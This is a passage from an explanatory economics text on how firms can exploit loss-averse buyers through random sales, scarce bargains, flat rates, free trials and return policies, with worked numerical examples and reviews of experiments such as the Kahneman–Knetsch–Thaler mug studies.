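A seller can do well even when the buyer foresees everything and picks her best plan, as long as the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the headphones are worth $120 to the 80% of customers they fit well and $100 to the other 20%. Customers try them on before paying, and production costs nothing.

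If the firm's advertising lets every customer work out in advance whether the headphones will fit, each one will pay up to what they are worth to her. The firm charges $100 and sells to everyone, because at $120 it would sell to only 80% of them and bring in an average of $96 across all customers.

Now suppose the firm advertises only the odds and a price of $108. A customer who plans to buy either way expects headphones worth $116 on average, which leaves her $8 after paying. The risk of a poor fit lowers her total by 0.8 × 0.2 × 20 × 2 = 6.40, so she expects 1.60. She plans to buy either way because this is better than staying away and much better than planning to buy only if the headphones fit well, which would risk sending her home with nothing after partly expecting to own them. If they fit badly, she still pays $108 for headphones worth $100 to her, because walking away would be worse.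 The firm earns $108 per customer instead of $100, and the average customer's total falls from 16 to 1.60.

Economists have studied this possibility in more general models. Karle, in *Creating Attachment through Advertising* (2013), finds that consumers will pay most when the firm discloses only some of the product's attributes, and that partial disclosure is best for a monopolist. Karle and Schumacher (2017), in *Advertising and attachment*, analyse a monopolist whose advertising gives customers verifiable information about how well the product suits them. This information changes their reference point and therefore what they will pay. The firm doesn't need to lie in either case, so the practice is harder to object to than a lowball, though customers in the example above would still do better if the firm told them more.

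An intermediary can also influence what price a buyer expects by choosing which offers she sees. Karle and Peitz (2016), in *De-Targeting*, consider a hotel portal that knows roughly what a user wants but also shows her rooms that will turn out not to suit her. If she saw only suitable rooms, she would think she was quite likely to end up in the cheaper one. Paying for the more expensive one would then feel like a loss, so hotels would compete hard on price. When she sees more rooms, she thinks she is less likely to end up in any particular one. A low price at one hotel then has less influence on how she feels about the others, so hotels can charge more. Karle and Peitz suggest that an estate agent might schedule visits to unsuitable houses for the same reason. The extra offers work only through the prices the buyer expects to pay, so the attachment effect plays no part.

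### Adding an option that spoils her best plan

The buyer's freedom to choose her best plan also depends on what else is on offer. Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, illustrates this with an imaginary man, Larry, who has η = 1 and λ = 3 and chooses among three options.

| Option | Total if he plans it and gets it | Total if he was expecting the sure $1,000 |
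|---|---|---|
| A sure $1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A 50% chance of $2,900, otherwise nothing | 0 | 900 |
| A 25% chance of $4,100, a 25% chance of $2,000, otherwise nothing | −262.50 | 1,050 |

When Larry is offered only the sure $1,000 and the $2,900 gamble, he plans to take the $1,000 and does so. Then someone adds the gamble with the $4,100 prize. If Larry expects the sure $1,000, he will be tempted to switch at the last moment, because the new gamble gives him a total of 1,050 and the sure money gives him 1,000. He knows this, so he can no longer plan on the $1,000. He would carry out a plan to take either gamble, and the $2,900 one is the better plan, so he chooses it. The added option lowers his expected total from 1,000 to 0, even though he doesn't take it.

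Larry's average winnings rise from $1,000 to $1,450, so his consumption utility rises, but his total utility falls sharply. Even so, the example shows that a buyer can't always protect herself by choosing her best plan, because an outsider who controls the menu can take that plan away without persuading her of anything.

Sellers might do this with occasional sale prices or a bargain in short supply. *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers* (Rosato, 2012) shows that a retailer with two similar goods can use limited availability to lead shoppers into a purchase that was unfavourable from the start.

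### Committing early, and selling in advance

All these tactics need a gap between forming the expectation and making the decision. Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 paper also covers people who commit themselves long before the outcome. By the time it arrives, they have become used to their choice, so the choice sets the reference point. A choice F is then a "choice-acclimating" personal equilibrium if

U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F′)

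for every alternative F′. She compares each option as it would feel once she had got used to it, and there is no separate test of whether she would follow through.

Under this rule, early commitment protects both Mara and Larry. Mara gets 100 − p if she commits to buying and 0 if she commits to not buying, so she pays at most $100. Larry can commit to the sure $1,000 and keep his total of 1,000, whatever other options he is offered.

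At λ = 3, the rule implies that a person who has to commit in advance would turn down a free ticket with a 10% chance of $100. The ticket is worth $10 on average, but the expected disappointment lowers her total by 18. Sarver shows that with η = 1, people can refuse such free chances under the rule whenever λ is above 2. Few people would refuse such a ticket, which is a reason to doubt either the rule or such a high λ.

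Advance selling gets a customer to commit early rather than making her attached to the product. Suppose a concert will be worth $140 to her if she is in the mood and $60 if she isn't, with equal odds. With no gain-loss utility, she would pay up to $100 for a ticket today. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the risk of disappointment lowers the ticket's value to her by $40, so she would pay only $60. The organiser therefore has to offer a much larger discount to sell to her early.

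*Selling in Advance to Loss Averse Consumers* (Karle and Möller, 2020) examines how information affects advance sales. Better information makes a customer less likely to buy something that doesn't suit her, but it can also give firms more reason to offer advance-purchase discounts, and so lead more people to buy early. An abstract of an earlier version reports that loss aversion weakens competition on prices but strengthens it on advance-purchase discounts. The customer can therefore benefit from the discount but be hurt by the general price level.

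### Which plan do people adopt?

If Mara pays $150 for the headphones, an observer can't conclude that someone else chose her plan, because she might simply value them at $150. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer raised a general version of this problem in 2006, showing that personal equilibrium alone restricts behaviour very little when the options are riskless. It fits any choices that someone could make by comparing options in pairs, even if the comparisons are circular.

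Freeman replies that the theory becomes testable if people choose their best self-consistent plan and the options include gambles. For example, someone who chooses A when offered only A and B, and also chooses A from a long menu, should never choose B from a shorter menu that includes A and takes all its options from the long one. The assumption that people choose their best self-consistent plan is also what limits Mara to $100 when everything is certain. Exploitation is easier to imagine without this assumption, though it becomes much harder to demonstrate.

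Exchange experiments suggest that expectations affect choices. Freeman describes one by Ericson and Fuster in which people who had been nearly certain of getting a mug were more likely to choose it over a pen. But the experimenters set those odds, so the result doesn't show which plan people adopt when several are available. A direct test would offer everyone the same product at the same known price, encourage some people to plan on buying it and others to plan on leaving it, and then give everyone time to reconsider. If people choose their best plan, the encouragement should not affect how many end up buying.

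Some buyers may not use their plans as a reference point. In the experiment by Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, people differed in which reference point they used. If Mara's reference point is the status quo, she will treat the headphones as a gain and the whole price as a loss, and she won't pay more than $50 even if the salesperson convinces her that she is going to buy them.

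## Pricing to buyers who dislike losing what they expected

When the price is fixed and known, Mara never has to pay more than $100 for headphones worth $100 to her, because she can plan not to buy them and keep to that plan. A shop can make that plan impossible to keep by sometimes charging so little that she knows she would buy. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014), in *Regular prices and sales*, worked out the most profitable way for a monopolist to do this. It would hold sales at random, even though its costs and customers stay the same, and the buyer would pay more on average than the product is worth to her.

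### A simple version with prices from $100 to $200

The shop first announces how often it will charge each price. As before, Mara then chooses the best plan among those she would carry out. Later she sees the actual price and decides whether to buy.

Heidhues and Kőszegi first assume she is loss-averse about the headphones but not about money. With η = 1, every dollar she pays lowers her total utility by 1 + 1 = 2, whatever she expected to pay.

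Let q be the probability with which she expected to end up with the headphones. If she buys, she gets 100, plus a gain of 100 relative to going without, which has weight 1 − q. If she leaves, she loses 100 relative to having them, which has weight q and counts three times. She buys if

100 + 100(1 − q) − 2p ≥ −300q

which simplifies to

p ≤ 100(1 + q)

So she will pay $100 even if she was certain that she wouldn't buy, and up to $200 if she was certain that she would. (Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that she buys when she is indifferent.)

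Suppose the shop charges $100, $110, and so on up to $190, each a tenth of the time. Mara can't plan never to buy, because she would buy at $100. She must therefore expect at least a 10% chance of getting the headphones, and that expectation would lead her to buy at $110 too. Her chance of getting them is then 20%, so she would also buy at $120. The same reasoning applies at each higher price until she expects to buy 90% of the time, which makes her just willing to pay $190. The only plan she would carry out is to buy at every price, and she pays $145 on average.

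If the shop uses smaller steps, its prices approach an even spread from $100 to $200, and the average approaches $150. If it had charged $150 every day, Mara would have planned to stay away and the shop would have sold nothing.

An even spread of prices is the shop's best choice only if the buyer doesn't compare what she pays with what she expected to pay. If she does, the shop earns more by adding a single high price, as it does in the full model.

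### Sale prices and a regular price

In the full model, losses of money also count three times as much as gains. This makes the shop's task harder because a buyer who expected not to buy will now buy only at $50 or less, and low sale prices make a high price feel like a loss by comparison. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that random prices still earn the shop more than $100 on average, however weak the buyer's loss aversion.

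Suppose Mara expects to buy in sales, which happen with probability Q at an average price of P, and not otherwise. The highest price at which she would then buy after all is

50 + 50Q + QP/2

With no sales this is $50. Each sale price that the shop adds raises it a little, so the next sale price can be slightly higher. The shop wants to give away as little as possible, so it charges each sale price just often enough to make the next one work. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that the sale prices then have the density

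(1 + ηλ) / [η(λ − 1)(v + p)]

which is 2/(100 + p) for Mara. They run from $50 to about $81. Adding up the density over that range gives the share of the time that the shop holds a sale:

2 × ln(181/150) ≈ 0.38

The average sale price is about $65. The shop charges one high regular price the remaining 62% of the time. *Regular Prices and Sales* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same share.

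The caption to their graph puts the regular price at about 1.47 times the product's value, or $147, which would make the average price about $116. The formula in their appendix gives a higher figure:

100 + 4QP/(1 + 2Q) ≈ 156

The average price is then about $122. The formula is probably right and the caption wrong. At $147, Mara would still strictly prefer buying every time to buying only during sales, so the shop could charge more. The argument holds with either number, and the table uses $156.

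| Mara's plan | Average value minus price | Expected gains and losses | Total | Would she carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, she would buy in a sale |
| Buy only in sales | 13 | −79 | −66 | Yes |
| Buy at every price | −22 | −44 | −66 | Yes |

Buying only in sales is good value, but it leaves Mara unsure whether she will get the headphones, and most of the time she goes home without something she had partly expected to own. Planning to buy at every price removes that uncertainty, but she overpays. At $156 the two plans are equally bad, and Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that she then chooses the one in which she buys more often.

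She would be better off if she never bought, with a total of 0 instead of −66, but she can't plan on that. At $50, buying does her no harm given what she expected. Because she knows she would buy at that price, she comes to expect the headphones, and that expectation makes the other prices hard to refuse. The strategy would fail if she could bind herself in advance, for example by leaving her bank card at home.

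Mara is worse off under both standards for judging harm to a loss-averse buyer. She pays $22 more on average than the headphones are worth to her, and her total utility is lower still. Heidhues and Kőszegi call the strategy manipulative for this reason, even though the shop doesn't lie and Mara predicts everything correctly. The strategy can even make a wasteful product profitable, such as headphones that cost $110 to make but are worth $100 to the buyer.

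### When random sales would fail

The shop has to keep to its announced prices even when it would earn more by raising them. On the day of a sale, for example, Mara already expects to buy, so the shop could cancel the sale and charge her more. If it did this regularly, customers would stop expecting bargains and would no longer be willing to pay the regular price. Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that a patient firm has reason to build a reputation for holding its sales. That is plausible for a supermarket with weekly customers, but not for a dealer who sees each customer once and may do better with a lowball.

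The shop also has to know what the product is worth to the buyer. At the prices in the table, someone who values the headphones at $200 would end up with a total of about 34, so he gains from shopping there. When customers value the product differently, those near the margin are the ones harmed. Heidhues and Kőszegi report that some of these buyers would still be better off never buying. They add that this comparison assumes Mara would spend the money well elsewhere. If another shop would have manipulated her into a different purchase, she might lose less at this one.

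Competition can end the practice if it happens early enough. Suppose two shops announce their prices before Mara decides which to visit. She would avoid a shop whose prices would leave her at −66, so both charge a fixed price equal to cost. This protects her only if she understands both shops' pricing strategies.

A cheap substitute protects Mara less. Suppose competing firms sell plain headphones, worth $60 to her, at $30. She will always buy one pair or the other, so the shop's better pair offers her only $40 of extra value. The shop can apply the same strategy to that $40. Its sale prices then run from $50 to about $62 and its regular price is about $92, for an average of $79. With a fixed price, it could charge at most $70.

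Unpredictable sales also work only if Mara can see the price without much effort. When she is already in a supermarket for groceries, she sees which other products are on sale and feels tempted. But she goes to a cinema only to watch a film, so she would have to find out the price first. If finding out costs her more than the lowest sale price, she can credibly plan never to go, and the firm does best with a fixed price. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest this is one reason cinemas rarely hold unpredictable sales.

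The strategy also depends on how the buyer judges gains and losses. If Mara treated the whole purchase as a single gain or loss, instead of counting the headphones and the money separately, she would pay up to $100 whatever she had expected. Random sales would also fail on a buyer who measures gains and losses from the status quo, because her limit would stay at $50.

### How well the model fits real prices

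Supermarket prices resemble the model's in several ways. Studies that Heidhues and Kőszegi cite found that supermarket prices change every two or three weeks on average, usually moving away from a regular price and soon returning to it. The regular price changes about once a year. During sales that last several weeks, the median product category's sale price changes in 48.7% of weeks, compared with only 6.1% for its regular price. Sale prices make up about 30% of supermarket price observations, not far from the 38% in Mara's example.

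The size of the discounts fits the model less well. Temporary prices in supermarkets average 22% below the regular price, but Mara's average sale price is more than 50% below the regular one. Weaker loss aversion or a cheap substitute would shrink the gap. Outside food, sales make up only 8% of price observations. Heidhues and Kőszegi expect fewer sales where customers can't easily see prices or where firms compete in advance, but knew of no evidence on whether sales follow that pattern across types of retailer.

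Sales also have more familiar explanations. A shop may charge a high price to customers who are in a hurry and cut it now and then for those who will wait. Customers also stock up when prices are low, which probably explains why purchases of some products jump so much during sales. The model leaves this out. Heidhues and Kőszegi say they are "unaware of compelling evidence" on how much their mechanism matters compared with others.

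They propose a way to tell the explanations apart. In their model, the shop sacrifices profit during sales and makes it back at the regular price. If the shop instead holds sales to reach customers who have been waiting, it should earn more on sale days, to make up for the future demand those sales use up. They had no systematic data on profits, and the indirect evidence they cite is mixed. A study of saltine crackers in a small US town found that low past prices raised current sales, which could reflect attachment, habit or brand loyalty. Another study found that mail-order customers ordered less after seeing a deep discount on an item for which they had recently paid a high price.

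In a more direct test of the attachment effect, Ericson and Fuster found that people would pay 20–30% more for an object when they had expected an 80–90% chance of being able to get it, rather than a 10–20% chance. Smith did not find the effect in a similar experiment. With λ = 3, the formula from the simple version implies an increase of about 60%, so even Ericson and Fuster's result suggests that a shop could gain less than Mara's numbers imply.

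### A scarce bargain beside a dearer substitute

A shop with two similar products can create the same uncertainty without changing its prices, by stocking too few of the cheaper one. The following example is Rosato's, with his proportions converted to dollars. Each customer wants at most one tablet.

| | Better tablet | Plainer tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to each customer | $120 | $80 |
| Cost to the shop | $72 | $40 |
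| Price | $60 | $120 |
| Share of customers who get one | 25% | 75% |

The shop advertises the better tablet at $60 and says openly that it has enough for only a quarter of its customers. It loses $12 on each of these tablets but makes $80 on each plainer tablet it sells to the rest, for an average of $57 per customer. If it had to serve every customer who wanted the product, it would sell only the better tablet, at $120, and earn $48 per customer.

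The price of $60 is just low enough that customers can't plan to ignore the offer. Once they partly expect to come home with a tablet, leaving with nothing would feel like a loss, so those who miss the bargain pay $120 for a tablet worth $80 to them. With η = 1 and λ = 3, each customer's expected total is −52.50, compared with 0 if she could have planned to stay home.

Stocking more of the bargain item makes customers more attached to the idea of buying, so they will pay more for the substitute, but fewer of them will need to buy it. Rosato finds that the shop always sells more of the expensive substitute than of the bargain.

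A seller can also profit by using the better product as bait, even if it sells that product at a loss, because missing out on it hurts buyers more. This may explain why some shops sell a few large televisions below cost on Black Friday, the day of sales after Thanksgiving in the United States. A more common explanation is that such offers bring in customers who then buy other things, but in Rosato's model the offer is profitable even if nobody buys more than one item.

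This strategy requires less of the shop than random sales do. The shop announces prices and stock levels, and customers can check the advertised price when they arrive. Rosato shows that the main results still hold if the shop commits only to the bargain's price and leaves the other price unannounced.

The US Federal Trade Commission's guides on bait advertising tell retailers to stock enough of an advertised product to meet reasonably expected demand, unless the advertisement clearly says supply is limited. In Rosato's model, that disclosure doesn't protect customers, because they already know exactly how scarce the bargain is and are still worse off on average than if they had never expected to buy.

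A ban on selling below cost would stop the shop in this example from offering the better tablet at $60. It would also end the random sales of Heidhues and Kőszegi's monopolist if its costs were above its lowest sale prices. But *Loss-leading in vertical markets* suggests such a ban could have drawbacks when the retailer buys from manufacturers. In that model, manufacturers sell little of the understocked product and make up for it with high wholesale prices. The extra markup may even leave consumers better off.

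Rosato cites several studies of what happens when products run out. In one, advertised items ran out about twice as often as comparable unadvertised items. Depending on the product and the shop, between 30% and 80% of customers were willing to buy a substitute in the same place. They were more willing if the missing product had been on sale or if the shop had announced limited supplies. Shoppers surprised by the shortage were more likely to leave with nothing.

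The last finding is hard to explain if disappointment alone drives people to the substitute, since surprised shoppers had been surest of getting the product. It fits Rosato's model better, because customers there plan to buy the substitute if the bargain has gone. Shoppers may also have other reasons to buy the substitute or leave. Someone who has driven to a shop at four in the morning would need to make another trip to buy elsewhere, and someone who feels that the shop misled her may leave in anger.

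Conlon and Mortimer ran a field experiment in which they removed top-selling snacks from vending machines. Most customers bought something else, and some removals raised the vendor's profit because people switched to products with higher margins. Loss aversion could explain why customers still bought a snack, but hunger could explain it equally well.

### Selling certainty through flat rates

Firms can also profit by removing uncertainty that customers face. Suppose Mara pays $1 per gigabyte for data and uses either 10 or 30 gigabytes a month, with equal odds. Her bill averages $20. With η = 1 and λ = 3, comparing each bill with the one she might have had lowers her expected total utility by another 10, so she would accept a flat rate of up to $30. A customer without loss aversion would pay at most $20 for the same usage.

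That $30 is as much as she pays in her heaviest month, so λ = 3 again looks too high. A milder version of the preference seems common. *Uncertain Demand, Consumer Loss Aversion, and Flat-Rate Tariffs* (Herweg and Mierendorff, 2013) reports ample evidence that people choose flat rates even when another tariff would give them a lower expected bill. In the paper's model, the seller's most profitable combination of a fixed fee and a price per unit is a flat rate if loss aversion is strong, demand varies a lot and an extra unit costs the seller little. The last condition matters because customers on a flat rate have no reason to limit their use.

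This is harder to call exploitation. At $25, Mara pays $5 more than her average metered bill, but she avoids a worry that would lower her utility by 10, so she is better off in total utility and worse off only in consumption utility. She would have a better reason to complain if she chose the flat rate because she overestimated how much data she uses. Her choice of tariff alone does not show whether she was avoiding worry or overestimating her use.

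### Why rivals may charge the same steady price

When firms compete for loss-averse customers, expectations can also keep prices from moving. *Competition and Price Variation when Consumers Are Loss Averse* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2008) models firms that sell different versions of a product, such as CDs by different singers, to people who expect to buy one of them. If everyone expects to pay $15, a price of $16 feels like a loss, which weighs more with buyers than the gain they would feel at $14. A firm that raises its price therefore loses more customers than it would win with an equal cut.

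With η = 1 and λ = 3, customers react twice as strongly to a small price rise as to a small cut. Suppose a firm has 100 customers and would lose ten for each dollar it adds to its price but gain only five for each dollar it cuts. A small rise pays only if the firm's margin is below $10 per customer, and a small cut only if it is above $20. Between those margins, the firm leaves its price alone. Its cost per customer can therefore move by up to $10 without changing the price, and a rival whose costs are several dollars higher may charge the same.

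Customers expect to pay $15 and every firm finds it best to charge $15, so the expectation sustains itself. Heidhues and Kőszegi predict that such uniform prices are more likely in concentrated industries, where each customer is worth more to a firm. They also find that loss aversion raises prices overall. A customer who is used to a product that suits her would feel switching to one that suits her less as a loss, so a rival has to offer a large discount to attract her.

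Heidhues and Kőszegi warn against treating identical prices that rarely change as evidence of a cartel, because firms in their model arrive at such prices without any agreement or repeated dealings. Customers in such a market pay more, but no single firm chooses their reference point, so they don't clearly count as exploited under the definition used here.

The prediction of uniform prices depends on when customers learn the prices and which product suits them. In the 2008 model, they form expectations before they see the prices. In *Competition under Consumer Loss Aversion* (Karle and Peitz, 2012), they see the prices first and only later find out which product suits them, as someone might when comparing holidays or furniture online. As on the hotel portal, one firm's low price then makes paying more elsewhere feel like a loss, which increases competition. Loss aversion about the product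 itself weakens competition, because customers become unwilling to accept a poor match to save money.

When the two firms have equal costs, the second effect is stronger, and prices fall if more customers know from the start which product suits them. When one firm has much lower costs, the first effect is stronger. The lower-cost firm then has a strong reason to undercut its rival, and the price gap is wider than it would be if all customers knew their tastes in advance. Giving customers better information early on would therefore help them when costs are equal, but would weaken competition when one firm's costs are much lower.

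## Free trials, return policies and the sense of ownership

Random sales and scarce bargains make customers expect a product before they have it. A free trial lets them take the product home and use it before deciding whether to pay. By then, refusing to pay means giving the product up. People tend to value a thing more because they own it, which Richard Thaler named the endowment effect in 1980. If the effect is strong, a customer may pay more at the end of a trial than she would have paid at the start.

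### Owners, buyers and choosers of mugs

The classic evidence is a coffee mug experiment in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). Every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University received a mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy. The experimenters ran four rounds and carried out the trades from one of them, picked at random.

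Because the mugs went to students regardless of who liked them, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but students traded at most four in any round. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

The students had no difficulty with trading itself. The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a value that differed from student to student. They made 33 trades over three rounds, exactly the number expected. A token is worth only its cash value, so nobody has a reason to be attached to one.

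The gap between selling and buying prices could arise because owners don't want to part with mugs or because buyers don't want to part with money. To tell these apart, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and picked between a mug and cash at each price, the same two options an owner has when deciding whether to sell.

The loss-aversion formula predicts how choosers, owners and buyers will value a mug if they measure gains and losses from the status quo. A chooser counts both the mug and the cash as gains, so she is indifferent when the cash equals the mug's value. An owner counts giving up the mug as a loss, and a buyer counts the money spent as a loss. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the owner wants at least twice the mug's value to sell it, and the buyer pays at most half its value.

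| | Owners | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median price, 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| Median price, 117 students at the University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| Formula for a mug worth $3.50 | $7.00 | $3.50 | $1.75 |

The results of the second experiment are close to what the formula predicts. In the first, buyers offered nearly as much as choosers, as though giving up a mug felt like a loss but paying for one did not. Owners asked at least twice as much as choosers in both experiments, so reluctance to give up the mug is the more dependable part of the effect, and it is also the part that matters at the end of a free trial.

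### Did the owners misunderstand the question?

Owners may have asked for too much out of a habit of haggling. To rule this out, Kahneman and colleagues ran another experiment with 59 people and drew the price at random from a list. Anyone who had agreed to trade at that price did so. Under this procedure, people do best by stating what the mug is worth to them. An owner who would be happy with $4 but holds out for $6 misses a sale if the draw is $5. Owners still asked for $5.75 and buyers offered $2.25.

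However, people may not see why it is in their interest to state their true valuation. *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) reports an experiment that combined the precautions used in earlier experiments with extensive training in the procedure, including practice rounds for real money. The gap between owners' and buyers' valuations was no longer significant.

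Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated Plott and Zeiler's 2005 experiment and also found no gap for mugs. But they found a persistent gap for lottery tickets, both in their own data and in Plott and Zeiler's unpublished results. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that the lotteries were the practice rounds, so participants priced them before they had been trained. Many of the valuations in those rounds were irrational, which suggests that people were still confused. Plott and Zeiler conceded that the abstract of their 2005 paper should have explained what the lotteries were for, but said they had never claimed to remove every such gap.

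A third attempt got a different result with the mugs. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, followed the same design and still found a gap, even among participants who never chose a plainly inferior option in the practice rounds. The gap appeared again with USB sticks. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* also focuses on people who had shown they understood the procedure.

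Confusion may well widen the gap, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the effect also appears where there is no pricing procedure to misunderstand. In one experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, students bargained face to face over chocolate bars that half of them had just won. Seven of the 35 pairs agreed on a sale, when 17.5 sales were expected, although 29 of the same pairs had traded a ticket redeemable for cash. An earlier experiment by Knetsch used no money. In a class that received mugs and could swap them for chocolate, 89% kept the mug. In a class that started with chocolate and could swap it for a mug, only 10% ended up with the mug. In a third class, where students chose between the two, 56% took the mug.

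### What trading experience changes

People who trade for a living seem to overcome the endowment effect. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2010) describes a 2003 study in which John List found that the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market were as ready to trade as standard theory predicts. That could be because experience removes the reluctance to trade, or because people who feel it don't become dealers. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) addressed this by giving participants trading experience within the experiment, and concluded that experience alone can remove the effect.

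Engelmann and Hollard distinguish people's uncertainty about which good they prefer from their uncertainty about the trade itself, and conjecture that the second matters more. If so, much of people's reluctance to make simple swaps comes from wariness about trading rather than attachment to what they own, and experienced traders may have learned to be less wary.

A few rounds of trading in a classroom don't seem to eliminate the gap between owners' and buyers' prices. Kahneman and colleagues report that prices did not converge with repetition, although in one of their experiments owners' median price fell from 3.8 times the buyers' to 1.8 times over five rounds.

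Most shoppers get little practice at selling what they own, so List's results offer them limited reassurance. They are better protected when the product is easy to replace. As Kahneman and colleagues point out, an owner has no reason to hold on to an item if she can buy a perfect substitute for less. If another shop sells the same headphones at a lower price, Mara can return her trial pair and soon replace it.

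### Ownership or the expectation of keeping it?

The owners in these experiments had a mug in front of them and probably also expected to take it home, and either could have been their reference point. Plott and Zeiler say their own experiments tested whether a good's value jumps at the point of ownership. They did not test later theories, such as Kőszegi and Rabin's, which might explain why the gap appears in some experiments but not others.

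At every price, owners and choosers had the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with the cash. If people measured gains and losses only against a plan they made after hearing the rules, both groups would have had the same best plan. Yet owners asked for twice as much, so ownership may matter in its own right. But Kőszegi and Rabin's reference point depends on recent expectations, and owners who received a mug before learning that they could sell it may already have expected to keep it, which could also explain the gap.

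Kahneman and colleagues also mention informal pilot experiments in which people received only a chance of getting a good, or the right to collect it later. Both seemed to produce weaker effects than giving people the good immediately. The weaker effect of a chance fits either theory, since someone with a 50% chance of getting a mug only half expects it. The weaker effect of later collection is harder to explain by expectations, because someone who is sure to get a mug next week should expect it as firmly as someone already holding it. These pilots were informal, however, so they are only weak evidence.

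Ericson and Fuster tested expectations more directly by varying people's chances of getting an object, and found that this affected how much people would pay for it. Smith did not find this effect. Such mixed results may arise partly because people use different reference points. The average across participants could show a small effect of expectations even if expectations matter a great deal to some of them.

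### What Mara will pay before and after a trial

Suppose again that headphones are worth $100 to Mara, with η = 1 and λ = 3. If she had no plan to buy them, she would pay at most $50 in the shop.

The shop lends her the headphones for 30 days instead. On the last day she can pay the price, p, or return them at no cost. If she is used to having them and has thought little about the bill, her reference point is having the headphones and paying nothing. Keeping them gives her 100 − p − 3p, and returning them gives her −300. So she now pays up to $100, twice her limit in the shop. Kahneman and colleagues list this kind of choice, between losing the good and losing the money, but their mug experiments did not include it.

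| What Mara is used to or counting on | Most she will pay to keep the headphones |
|---|---|
| Returning them at the end of the trial | $50 |
| Having them, with no thought of the bill | $100 |
| Having them and paying the stated price | $200 |
| Having them, with the money already paid and refundable | $200 |

At a price of $80, Mara would refuse to buy the headphones without a trial, but she buys them after one. The headphones are worth $100 to her, so her consumption utility is $20 higher than if she had never tried them. Her total utility is lower, however, because the unexpected $80 bill leaves her at −220. On the last day of the trial, paying is still better than returning the headphones, which would leave her at −300.

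If she pays more than $100, she overpays even if we count only the headphones' consumption value. At $130, she keeps them only if she has come to expect both to have them and to pay for them. If she thinks ahead, she can plan from the start to return them, and she would stick to that plan because someone who expects to be without headphones pays no more than $50. So if reference points came only from plans, a careful customer could enjoy a free month and return the headphones. The shop gains from her only if having them at home changes her reference point despite her plan.

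The last row of the table describes an ordinary purchase with a right of return. After a few weeks, Mara is used to owning the headphones and having paid for them. Keeping them gives her 100 − p. If she returns them, the refund counts as a gain of p and giving up the headphones counts as a loss of 300, so she keeps them at any price up to $200. The bill at the end of a free trial feels like a loss, while a refund only feels like a gain, so the refund gives her less reason to return the headphones. By this reasoning, a shop does better to take the money first and promise a refund, provided that the promise is enough to get her to pay.

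If returning the headphones costs $10 in postage, every limit in the table rises by $10. A customer with no gain-loss utility would also pay up to $110 to keep headphones worth $100. A shop can therefore make even customers who aren't attached to the product overpay slightly by making returns inconvenient.

### Learning, reassurance and forgetting

A customer may keep a product after a trial because she has grown attached to it, but she may also have found that she likes it, read the offer as a sign of quality, or missed the deadline.

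Some customers learn from a trial that the headphones are better than they thought and others that they are worse, so if their first guesses were right on average, learning should not change the average value they place on the headphones. Attachment raises what people will pay even if they learn nothing. The mug experiments come close to isolating attachment, because everyone examined a mug, either their own or a neighbour's, and owners had theirs too briefly to grow sentimental or learn to use it better. The experiments show that attachment can arise without learning, but not how much each contributes to what people will pay after a month of use.

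A generous return policy can reassure customers because it costs less to offer on a good product. Suppose each return costs the shop $15, and customers send back 10% of good headphones but 60% of poor ones. The policy then costs $1.50 per sale on the good ones and $9 on the poor ones, so customers can reasonably trust a seller who offers it. This reassurance affects people who have only read the offer, whereas attachment can't raise what customers will pay until they have the product, or at least expect to have it. Researchers could therefore separate the two effects by promising everyone the same right of return, letting only some customers take the product home, and comparing what the two groups will pay.

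A customer who forgets about a free trial pays if it renews automatically, but not if she has to sign up to continue. A customer who has grown attached to the product pays in the first case and has a reason to sign up in the second. Randomly assigning people to the two kinds of trial would show how much revenue comes from inaction, although some who wanted the product would fail to sign up because it was a chore. Einav and colleagues' findings on inattentive subscribers suggest that inaction could account for a large share of revenue. A high rate of conversion from free to paid is therefore weak evidence of attachment when the trial renews automatically.

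### When a right of return helps the buyer

Trials and returns are most useful to customers who don't know what a product is worth to them. Suppose headphones cost $100 and are equally likely to be worth $140 or $60 to Mara. If she can't return them, she breaks even on average in consumption terms. If she can return them for free and has no gain-loss utility, she keeps them when they're worth $140, returns them when they're worth $60, and comes out $20 ahead on average.

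Attachment can cancel this benefit. Once a customer with λ = 3 is used to owning the headphones and having paid for them, she keeps them at any price up to twice their value to her. She keeps the pair worth $60 because the $100 price is below her limit of $120. Her average gain falls back to zero, and the shop earns $100 from every customer instead of from half of them. She would still return a pair worth only $40, since her limit would then be $80, so the right of return protects her only from larger mistakes.

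A longer return period gives Mara more time to find out whether the headphones suit her. It also gives her more time to get used to them, but that may make little difference, because the owners in the mug experiments asked for twice as much almost as soon as they had their mugs. She can protect herself better by asking, before the deadline, whether she would take the headphones or $100 in cash if she had neither. The choosers in the experiments faced the same kind of decision, and for the pair worth $60 she would take the cash.

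## Low deductibles and extended warranties

A firm can also charge Mara for protecting things she already owns. Insurance against small losses is useful for measuring overpayment, because anyone who knows the price and the chance of a claim can work out what the cover is worth on average.

### Paying $100 for $25 of cover

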